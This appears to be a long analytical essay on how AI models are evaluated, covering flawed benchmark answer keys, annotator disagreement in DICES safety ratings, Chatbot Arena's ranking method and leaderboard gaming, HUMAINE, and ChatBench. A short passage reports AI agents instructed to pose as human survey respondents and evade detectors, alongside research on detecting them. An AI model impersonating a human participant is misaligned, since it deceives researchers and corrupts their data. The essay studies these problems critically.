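Sometimes the answer key is right but the scoring program rejects a correct answer. In GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" as the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, and 93% of those faults were of this kind. HLE uses a model judge to avoid this problem.

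### Effects on rankings

Corrections change rankings most when models score near the maximum. Truong and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, where earlier auditors had judged about 5% of the questions invalid. The revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. On HLE, where all seven models scored far below the maximum, Zhai and colleagues' revisions separated two tied models but left the order otherwise unchanged.

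The evidence from MMLU is weaker than it first appears. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to first in virology when they counted only sound questions, but the 16th place was among more than 50 models and the first place among only ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, and each of the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly.

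Their other main example seems to contain a mistake. GPT-4's score in human sexuality supposedly fell from 0.91 on all questions to 0.43 on the sound ones. It would have had to miss about 47 of the 83 sound questions, but a score of 0.91 on all 131 means it missed only about 12.

### Correct answers to unrepresentative questions

Experts can correct wrong answers in the key once they find them, but this doesn't make the questions any more like what users ask. Truong and colleagues' method compares a benchmark's questions with one another, so if they are all tidy exam questions, it won't flag any of them for that. They acknowledge that their work does not address content validity, which is whether the questions cover what the test is supposed to measure.

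Repairing a benchmark can make it less representative. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in fields where experts could reliably settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. They were more cautious in subjective fields, and they placed most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities in the uncertain group. Dropping that group makes the labels more reliable, but it tilts HLE, which was already 41% mathematics, further towards subjects with checkable answers.

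HLE's creators acknowledge this limit. They banned open-ended questions so that a program could grade the answers, and write that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research. Benchmarks built around practical tasks are closer to real use, but auditors have found wrong labels in those too, including in τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations.

Exam scores are still useful for ruling models out. A model that fails the thyroid question may lack knowledge that a patient needs, and finding this out takes very little effort. Showing that a model can help the patient requires different evidence. Researchers can keep the exam questions and have people answer them with a chatbot's help, or they can collect the incomplete messages that real patients write. The second approach needs a new standard of success. One doctor might want the chatbot to ask the man with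 tingling fingers about his operation, while another might want it to send him straight to hospital, and an auditor could not use a textbook to decide which reply belongs in the answer key.

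## Crowd workers' disagreement over which chatbot replies are safe

When no textbook can settle whether a reply is right, testers often ask several people to judge it and store the most common answer as the reference label. They commonly ask three to five annotators, too few to show much about how people disagree. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected about 60 to 120 ratings for each chatbot reply and published every annotator's answers.

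### The DICES ratings

The conversations come from a collection in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot described in 2022, into saying something unsafe. Each has at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from annotators in the US and India. The smaller set, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, and 123 annotators in the US rated all of them. The researchers later removed 19 annotators for poor work, leaving 104.

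Annotators answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. A single "yes" made an annotator's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Because a single "yes" was enough, an annotator who wrongly clicks "yes" on 1% of questions would rate about 15% of harmless replies as unsafe.

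*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators.

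The researchers picked this example to illustrate their point, and the overall pattern is less clear. Across all 1,340 conversations, ratings did not clearly differ by race or gender alone with other characteristics held constant, but they did differ for some combinations of the two. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to choose something other than "safe". The paper is inconsistent on whether older annotators saw more or less danger.

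### How a majority vote makes one label

Majority voting stores the most common rating and discards the rest. If 60 of 100 annotators rate a reply "safe" and 40 rate it "unsafe", the stored label is "safe", and a model that classifies the reply as unsafe loses a point.

Now suppose 75 of the annotators belong to group A and 25 to group B. In group A, 20 people say "unsafe", and in group B, 20 people do. Most of group B therefore disagrees with the label. If the tester had recruited equal numbers from the two groups, and each group had voted in the same proportions, the label would have changed:

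| Panel | "Unsafe" in group A | "Unsafe" in group B | Total "unsafe" | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 from A, 25 from B | 20 | 20 | 40 | Safe |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | 13 | 40 | 53 | Unsafe |

The label changes once group B makes up more than about 44% of the panel, even though nobody has changed their mind. In a real example, the full panel labelled the lynching reply unsafe, although there was no majority for "unsafe" among its White annotators.

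A small panel's label also depends partly on chance. If 40% of the people a tester might recruit would call a reply unsafe, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of labeling it unsafe by majority vote, and a panel of 25 still has a 15% chance. Recruiting more people in the same way reduces this risk, but it can't correct an unrepresentative mix of people.

Expert labels aren't a neutral alternative to the crowd's. Google's in-house safety specialists also labelled DICES-350, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A model that matched the crowd perfectly would score only 66% against the specialists. But the specialists also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels may reflect company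 policy better than they reflect what users find acceptable.

### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Suppose one calls 30 of 100 replies unsafe, the other calls 35 unsafe, and they give the same label to 65. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 56%, so κ is only 0.20.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and works even if some of them skipped some items:

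α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. For the two annotators above, it is also about 0.2.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated alpha within demographic groups on DICES-350. It ranged from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latine women. White men were near the top at 0.22, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". There were only nine White men and nine Asian women, though, and most of the group differences were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

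People in the same group still disagreed a lot. Latine women agreed with one another only slightly more (0.24) than with everyone else (0.20). Demographic group therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, and one person from each group could not represent the rest of that group.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make the average of a large panel unstable. If r is the typical agreement between two annotators, a standard formula from psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of an average of k annotators:

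R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the average correlation between pairs of annotators (r) is 0.2, the mean rating from five annotators has a reliability of 0.56, and the mean from 104 annotators has a reliability of 0.96. A second panel of 104 people recruited the same way would therefore produce almost the same averages, but a panel with a different mix of people might produce different averages that were just as stable.

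One overall figure can also hide large differences between items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much people agreed on them. The share of items with low consensus ranged from 3% to 50%.

### Careless work, unclear questions and different views

An alpha of 0.2 could mean that annotators clicked at random, understood the question differently or held different views. The remedies are, respectively, better quality control, clearer instructions and a decision about whose views should count.

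Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless work by checking for annotators who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast. Homan and colleagues also list unusually frequent disagreement with others as a warning sign, though someone inspected each case by hand before removing the annotator. Using this sign is risky because a careful person with a minority view would show it too. The filter also changed the panel's make-up. According to the published breakdowns, 14 of the 19 people removed from DICES-350 were men, and none were Latine.

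An unclear question can lower agreement even when annotators are careful. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team judged whether later research had resolved each of 90 scientific questions. Their kappa was 0.17. The paper partly attributes this low agreement to its instructions, which did not specify how much evidence made a question "substantially resolved". It recommends using fewer labels, defining them by conditions that annotators can check, and testing human agreement before scoring models against them.

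In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of disagreement in DICES-350. They listed what each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject. For each annotator, a program then learned simple rules that predicted the "unsafe" ratings, and the researchers compared those rules with ones learned from the specialists' labels.

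Some annotators misread the task and marked replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had answered safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the instructions didn't say whether that was acceptable. Judgments also differed by age. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the talk towards Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

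The program only finds patterns, so the researchers had to decide which ones reflected mistakes and which reflected values. They also report using all 123 annotators, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so careless work could explain some of the patterns.

### Averaging disagreement away or keeping it

The traditional view is that disagreement is noise. Individual annotators misread questions and get tired, and averaging cancels many of these errors. A company also needs a single answer for each reply, because it must either block the reply or allow it. The opposing view is that a majority vote discards information about who objects and how many do, and that it regularly overrules the same minorities.

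Averaging is the better choice when the question has one answer, most annotators can find it and they make different mistakes, as when they check whether a reply contains a phone number. If annotators share a misconception, for example about a safe dose of a drug, a larger crowd will only repeat it more reliably, and the tester needs a pharmacist. When the question is whether people find a reply insulting, the tester wants to measure their reactions, so the label should record how many people gave each answer. DICES includes both types of question, since its annotators judged false claims as well as unfair bias.

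A company can keep every annotator's answer and still decide which replies to block. It could block any reply that 30% of annotators call unsafe, for example, which at least makes the choice of threshold visible. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules specific to underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that an objection from any group counts. This can only increase the number of replies labelled unsafe, and a chatbot trained on such labels might refuse more harmless requests.

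The choice of annotators matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), men rated model replies as 18% less toxic than women did. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions was preferable in everyday situations, and average preferences were similar across all the demographic groups it recorded. A tester could run a small pilot with a varied panel to see whether ratings differ between groups before paying for a large panel.

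### How many annotators per reply

A tester with money for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies or 100 ratings on each of ten. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice using the patterns of disagreement in DICES and other datasets. They invented one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another whose answers were partly random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show the first model to be better.

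The answer depended on which score was used. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, while total variation compares all the proportions. A model that splits 51 to 49 on a reply where people split 90 to 10 therefore gets a poor total variation score, even though the majorities match. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise by resampling real annotators. This accounted for the same people rating many replies, which lets one harsh annotator affect many labels.

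| Score, on DICES | 2025 simulation | 2026 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common answer | 1,000 ratings, 1 per reply | 5,000 ratings, 40 per reply |
| Difference across all the proportions | 500 ratings, 80 per reply | 1,000 ratings, 100 per reply |

The table gives the smallest budget that worked and the best number of annotators per reply at that budget. When the 2026 simulation made the second model's answers less random, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to tell the two models apart by accuracy, but 2,500 were enough using the full proportions.

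In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty, who worked on both simulations, conclude that the usual one to five annotators are often too few and that testers often need more than ten. They still advise testers who use accuracy as their metric to add replies rather than annotators. The newer DICES result conflicts with that advice, although on a dataset of toxic comments, one annotator per comment was still best for accuracy.

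Learning what each group thinks takes more people than telling two models apart, which is the task in these simulations. With nine White men, for example, the estimated share of White men who find a reply unsafe could be off by about 33 percentage points either way.

### From hurried ratings to AI-written answers

More annotators help only if they read carefully. Crowd workers paid by the task earn more per hour if they hurry, an incentive that the unpaid visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena don't have. Hurried reading became a bigger problem as models began to write more fluently. In a 2021 study, Karpinska and colleagues examined how Mechanical Turk workers rated stories. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites the study as evidence that testers needed expert readers, such as English teachers, to tell human writing from a model's. *All That's 'Human'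 Is Not Gold* (2021) advised testers to train crowd workers with examples, and preferably to choose tasks that give people a reason to care whether the text is useful.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers who were asked to summarise abstracts used a language model to do it. The estimate is based on the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects model-written text. Summarising is easy to delegate to a model, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

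More recently, in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people's opinions on drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and someone who pasted text may only have used a model to fix their grammar. Even so, the gap is large enough that the choice of platform matters.

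These studies looked at written answers. AI use would be harder to spot in ratings like those in DICES, because a click on "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no text to inspect. It would also distort tests of model judges, because if annotators copy their ratings from a chatbot, a judge's measured agreement with people is partly agreement with that chatbot.

Participants in online studies may also secretly use chatbots. If researchers compare people who use a chatbot with people who are supposed to work alone, and some of the second group use one too, the measured effect shrinks. If an AI agent completed the whole study, the researchers would unknowingly be studying a simulated user instead of a person. Xu and Malkin found no such agents in their 2025 data. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that weren't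 meant for them, but a dishonest participant could instruct an agent to behave differently.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested agents told to imitate a particular respondent throughout a survey. Programs that look for AI-written text easily caught simple uses of a model, but they did little better than guessing against these agents. The agents still left distinctive traces in their behavior across the survey. A detector that combined several traces was 14 percentage points more likely than the best existing detector to rank an AI response as more suspicious than a human one. A single trace offers weaker protection because someone can instruct the agent to avoid it.

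Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, asking workers directly about AI use, and including open-ended attention checks and instructions aimed at AI agents. A model can easily pass standard attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree". On Prolific, the researchers asked a group of 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but use there was already so low that this could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the data worse.

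Researchers can also supervise participants in person, which makes secret AI use much harder but changes how participants behave. In Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot with 88 students, the researchers saw no participants browsing other websites during the survey, something people online often did.

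## Public votes as a measure of quality on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so nobody has to write an answer key or decide whom to recruit.

### How votes become a ranking

The site selects two models to reply to a visitor and labels them "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can keep chatting before choosing a winner, declaring a draw or marking both models as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explain that they ask for comparisons because a large crowd of strangers would not all use a marking scale the same way. They also filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.

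A simple count of wins would penalise models that happened to face strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a strength ξ such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

Truong and colleagues used the same formula to find suspect benchmark questions, with a question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The site then converts them to ratings R on a scale like the one for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning:

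P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, A should win 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%, of the votes. With a lead of 20 points, A should win only 53%. A model can therefore rank several places above another and still lose nearly half of their contests.

The site can rank two models without comparing them directly. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the formula implies that A tends to beat C. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change them. The ratings can show which model people prefer, but not whether any model is good enough for a particular job.

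The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and has since shortened its name to Arena. Arena now claims more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes its move beyond measuring preferences to measuring factuality and how well models work as agents.

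### Advantages over a fixed test

Chiang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks have few open-ended questions, can leak into training data, and require a correct answer, which some tasks don't have. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask new questions every day, so developers can't train a model on a stored answer key. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in more than 100 languages, although 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues also report that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments.

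A large number of votes can separate models of similar quality. A tester would need roughly 1,100 direct votes between two models to distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%, and few studies with paid participants could afford that for every pair. The founders also developed a statistical check for manipulation, which compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags visitors whose choices are too improbable.

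For some requests, a vote is close to the ideal measurement. A visitor who wants a politer version of an email can read two drafts and see at once which is better. Visitors who ask whether someone taking warfarin can add ibuprofen will find it harder to vote well, because they probably don't know the answer.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people rate answers more highly for sounding right. The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, and the models are long obsolete: Command 6B and 52B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and, in the second experiment, Llama 2 13B.

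In the first experiment, one group of workers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting information in the request.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. They checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

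| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, these rates suggest that they caught only about one in eleven errors in the authoritative answers, but just over half in the cautious ones. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

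The researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked the answers, and judging by their percentages, they checked only about 50 to 60 per row. So the authoritative answers may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones. But the gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

The workers also seem to have let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The workers marked more factual errors in those answers, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Across all answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may come across as more assertive, but the answers they had made cautious received the lowest quality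 ratings.

Chatbot Arena's visitors might do better than these workers, since they ask about things that interest them and may know the subject. But nobody asks them to check facts before voting.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

The operators have tried to remove the influence of presentation from the ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a model's strength no longer has to explain the votes it wins by writing longer answers. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

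P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

where z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment, and γ is the effect of length, which the program estimates from the votes. Dividing by the sum of the lengths makes z measure the relative difference between them. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives z = 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. If γ were 1, a model that always wrote twice as much as an equally strong opponent would win 58% of the votes. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

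Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models from 2024, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

The adjustment can remove too much. A step-by-step explanation is longer and may also be better, and the formula can't separate the votes it won for length from those it won for reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials, in which researchers could vary the length deliberately. The adjustment also misses any feature that nobody thought to count, so a short, plain and confidently false sentence would receive no penalty.

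### Private testing before release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model. These developers could then release the version that scored best, and the site never published the scores of the others. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

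A rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. If R̂₁ to R̂_N are the ratings of N equally good versions, then

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂ₖ]

where E means the average over many repetitions. Suppose each rating has a margin of error of 20 points either way. The best of 27 equally good versions would then come out about 20 points too high on average. That is worth only a 53% win rate, but it can be several places on a crowded leaderboard.

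Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Arena argued more convincingly that votes cast after release correct a lucky score. It estimated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. The inflated score therefore matters most around the launch, when a developer is most likely to advertise it.

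Arena also objected to a simulation that showed a far larger advantage, because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions themselves. The paper also reports the simulation's result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

### Unequal access to voters' prompts

Developers whose models appear more often also see more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the small developer Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest companies often have several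 of these models.

The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of this data to estimate how much it helps. Raising the share of Arena data in the training examples from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model judge instead of voters. The experiment still shows that training on Arena data can improve a model on this kind of prompt without improving it much elsewhere, but not how many rating points the data would add on the live site.

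The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear unusually rarely. Arena also had a stake, since it was defending its main product.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reported that the high rank confused people who tried the model. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Chatbot Arena's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the released version to the site.

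Surge AI sells data from human annotators, so it has an interest in criticising free votes. It reports that the customised model, when asked for the time, gave a long reply with bullet points, bold text and emoji but did not answer the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, though it used its own judgment as the standard.

The Maverick episode is a more serious problem for using votes to measure quality than ratings that are high by chance. More votes would correct those ratings, but they would only confirm the rank of a model that people prefer for its style.

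The operators changed several rules afterwards. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provide for a public list of retired models. Developers who publish a score shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

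Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The April 2026 rules still let developers test multiple versions, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately. Willison had complained that the operators' first response did not address this point. He argued that publishing only the best version's score rewards attempts to game the ranking and hides how many versions were tried.

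### HUMAINE's recruited participants

HUMAINE, a study by the recruitment platform Prolific, kept Chatbot Arena's side-by-side comparison but replaced self-selected visitors with recruits. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and paid them £9 an hour. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, such as Americans aged 55 and over or British Green voters. One person could belong to several groups.

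Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. They had to send at least three messages. The median conversation had six turns, whereas Chatbot Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect careless messages and warn the people who sent them, and removed anyone who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample).

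Each participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The study collected 119,890 judgments, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and gives each language model a separate adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data, so that deliberately over-recruited groups would not count for too much.

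Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of them on the overall question. Rankings differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group was on average 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, had these ranks:

| Country | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
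|---|---|---|
| US | 1st | 5th |
| UK | 2nd | 10th |

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But noise is unlikely to explain why age mattered most. There were fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each age group had more data on average, and the models' ranks within it should have moved less by chance.

Rankings also depended on what participants were asked to judge. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style, and Magistral Medium came second on fluidity but twelfth on trust. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. An ordinary chat about football or cooking probably gives people little evidence for comparing two models' ethics.

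All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants the study recommends. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis. Their sample also consists of people who signed up for paid online studies. Census weights can correct the share of participants over 55, but those participants may still differ from other people their age.

HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena are also both poor tests of how well a model gathers information from someone, because they send every message to both models. Suppose a participant mentions a headache, and Model A asks whether it began suddenly while Model B recommends rest. The participant's answer to A's question also goes to B, which never asked it. Petrova and colleagues accept this limitation because separate conversations would diverge and be hard to compare.

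### What better sampling and more questions leave unmeasured

HUMAINE's age differences are a good reason to doubt that Chatbot Arena's volunteers represent all users. They don't show how much the volunteers distort Arena's ranking. Measuring that would require comparing how HUMAINE and Arena rank the same models, but Petrova and colleagues instead mention HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th. Self-selection is the easiest of the problems to fix, since a tester with enough money can recruit a better sample.

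A single vote merges many qualities, and asking several questions only partly separates them. In HUMAINE's pilot, 514 people rated models on 30 scales, and their ratings of how well a model did the task were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of its reasoning. Similarly, crowd workers marked extra factual errors in off-topic answers. If a developer adds a separate question about accuracy, many people will answer it from their overall impression.

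The most serious weakness is that people can like an answer that doesn't help them, and neither repair addresses this. Hosking and colleagues' workers were paid, had time and were told to look for errors, yet they still missed most of the errors in the confident answers. A more representative crowd could miss the same errors, and asking voters separate questions would only record their mistaken confidence in more detail. However, the evidence for this is old and indirect, and voters may catch more of the errors that current models make.

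HUMAINE doesn't settle the matter either, although health was its most common topic. GPT-4.1 read the transcripts and judged that 92.6% of the conversations had achieved their purpose, but nobody checked what people did with the advice.

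## The same exam questions answered by people with a chatbot

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so nobody could mark what they learned from the conversation. Researchers who give people exam questions to answer with a chatbot's help can mark the answers against a key. They can also put the same questions directly to the model and compare its score with that of the people who used it.

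### An early study with GPT-3

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had people use language models for five tasks: chatting about social situations, answering questions, solving crosswords, summarising texts and writing metaphors. They compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) with Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs.

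For the question-answering task, 342 Mechanical Turk workers took quizzes drawn from 30 MMLU questions, with a model's help on half of each quiz. People using TextDavinci got 69% right, and people using the other models got between 48% and 54%. For models below first place, a model's score alone sometimes poorly predicted how well people did with its help. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage scored lowest alone, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best result. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci.

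Each exam subject had only six questions, and Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority. But the recorded conversations suggest that they could happen because people adjust to the model they are using, while a benchmark gives every model the same wording. One Davinci user found that typing "cancer is caused by..." worked better than asking what causes cancer. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the study, describes users who repeated a question and trusted the answer if it stayed the same.

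People were also poor judges of how much a model had helped them. In the crossword task, they rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one, and they did worse with it on another.

### ChatBench's design

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) repeated the question-answering test on a much larger scale. They used two models, GPT-4o and Meta's small open-weight Llama-3.1-8b, and 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. All the questions had passed an error check by Gema and colleagues and another by Chang's team, so wrong answer keys should explain little of the results.

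The participants were US crowd workers recruited through Prolific. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot running one of the two models. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned the model and the order of use. In the answer-first order, people tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, so the researchers could see whether the chatbot changed their minds. In the direct-to-AI order, they could use the chatbot at once, as people usually do. Everyone had to send at least one message per question, and nobody could copy and paste the question into the chat.

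The researchers also tested each model alone in two main ways, collecting 50 answers per question with each method. In the letter-only method, which is MMLU's usual format, the model can reply only with a letter. In the free-text method, the model gets the question and options without instructions and can reply at any length, and GPT-4o then picks out the final answer.

The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, some from two pilots. The results below come only from the main study, for which the researchers recruited 650 people.

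### Scores for people, models and both together

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model, direct-to-AI | People with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
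| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
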